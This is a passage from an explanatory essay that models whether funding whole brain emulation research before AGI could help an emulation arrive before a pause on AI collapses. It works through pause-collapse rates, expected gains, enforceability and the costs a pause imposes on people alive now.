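Metaculus users give uploading a 4.5% chance of arriving within five years after AGI. That could be consistent with an estimate of one or two years for the technical work, since weak demand or legal restrictions could add to the delay.

### Keeping a pause in place

A society that wanted emulations before other AGI would have to pause AI while emulation was still decades away. If emulation took 20 years to develop and the pause had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, the pause would have about a 12% chance of lasting long enough. A pause that began after AGI might need to last only a year or two, because AGI could help develop emulation, but it would delay more powerful AI, not AGI itself.

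*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* models the later kind of pause. It assumes that the pause collapses at a constant monthly rate h, so its chance of lasting t months is e⁻ʰᵗ. If emulation takes T months, finishing D months earlier helps only if the pause would have collapsed during those last D months. When D is small, the probability of this is:

V ≈ h × D × e⁻ʰᵀ

Finishing early helps little if h is very low, because the pause will probably outlast the project anyway, or if h is very high, because the pause will probably collapse long before either finishing date. The derivative of V with respect to h is D × e⁻ʰᵀ × (1 − hT), which is zero when h = 1/T. Finishing early therefore helps most when the average length of a pause equals the time needed to build an emulation, and V is then D/(eT).

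The essay takes T as 12 months and D as 0.3 months, the time that $100 million of research before AGI might save:

V ≈ 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

This is the best case, and h is unlikely to have exactly the right value, so the essay uses 0.3% instead. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, a 10% chance that politics would permit a pause if they were, and a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if they arrived in time. Multiplying these together, spending $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million.

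V is small mainly because D is small. The essay assumes that AGI would redo nearly all the earlier research, and that money spent beforehand could reveal little about how neurons change over time. If AGI were ten years away, the essay estimates that the entire field would spend about $600 million by then and save only two months. A project that worked out the rules governing how neurons change before AGI arrived could save several months by itself, which would make V many times larger. The essay calls this unlikely because almost nobody is working on the problem.

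The assumption that a pause would collapse at a constant rate matters less, but it is also doubtful. Governments might agree to a pause of exactly 12 months. If emulation were equally likely to take any time between 6 and 24 months, saving 0.3 months would raise its chance of arriving before the pause ended by 0.3/18, or 1.7 percentage points. A pause might also become more stable as emulation got closer, because governments could see that they would not have to wait much longer.

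In the model, emulation doesn't affect whether a pause happens, but the prospect of emulation might make one more likely. If a $100 million project raised the chance of a one-year pause before AGI by 0.25 percentage points, the expected delay would be about 0.9 days, slightly more than the estimated spillover. A project might not achieve even that increase, because governments would probably decide whether to pause based on what AI was doing, and one emulation project would rarely affect their decision.

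They might not be able to enforce a pause. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it is probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen replies that imperfect bans can still help, as a lock helps even though a determined burglar can break it. He suggests that opposition to nuclear power delayed or stopped some kinds of reactor by making them expensive to develop. Similar pressure might slow AI without a complete ban, although a determined company or country could continue.

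A pause would also have downsides for people alive now. The LessWrong essay *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* discusses a 2026 paper in which Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Someone with a few years left to live might reasonably object to waiting for emulation, especially if an aligned superintelligence could cure them sooner. A pause of one or two years would be easier to defend against this objection than one of several decades.

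### If emulation had AI's budget

Much larger funding could change the result. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes Schons's optimistic estimate of about $1 billion for a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. Human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. The total is still less than the world now spends on AI research in a year.

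With that much money, researchers could build the microscopes, test the whole process on mice and run millions of experiments on neurons before AGI arrived. Suppose this cut the work remaining after AGI from 12 months to 6. The simple formula is inaccurate for such a large saving, so the last two columns of the table use the exact difference, e⁻ʰ⁽ᵀ⁻ᴰ⁾ − e⁻ʰᵀ.

| Monthly rate of collapse | Chance the pause lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months | Gain from saving 6 months |
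|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.3 points | 5 points |
| 8.3% | 37% | 0.9 points | 24 points |
| 30% | 3% | 0.3 points | 14 points |

If a society had already paused AI, emulation research that saved six months could make a real difference. It would add percentage points to the chance that an emulation is ready before the pause collapses. But new laboratories take years to build and staff, and according to the essay, there would be almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away.

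Funding on this scale could also divert enough money from AI research to slow it significantly. If $50 billion a year moved out of a $150 billion AI research budget, and progress slowed in proportion, five years of AI progress would take seven and a half. Spillover would also grow, and other investors might replace some of the missing money. According to the essay, such spending on emulation is unlikely before AGI. A company that expects AGI by 2030 has little reason to move a third of its research budget to a technology that might be ready in the late 2040s.
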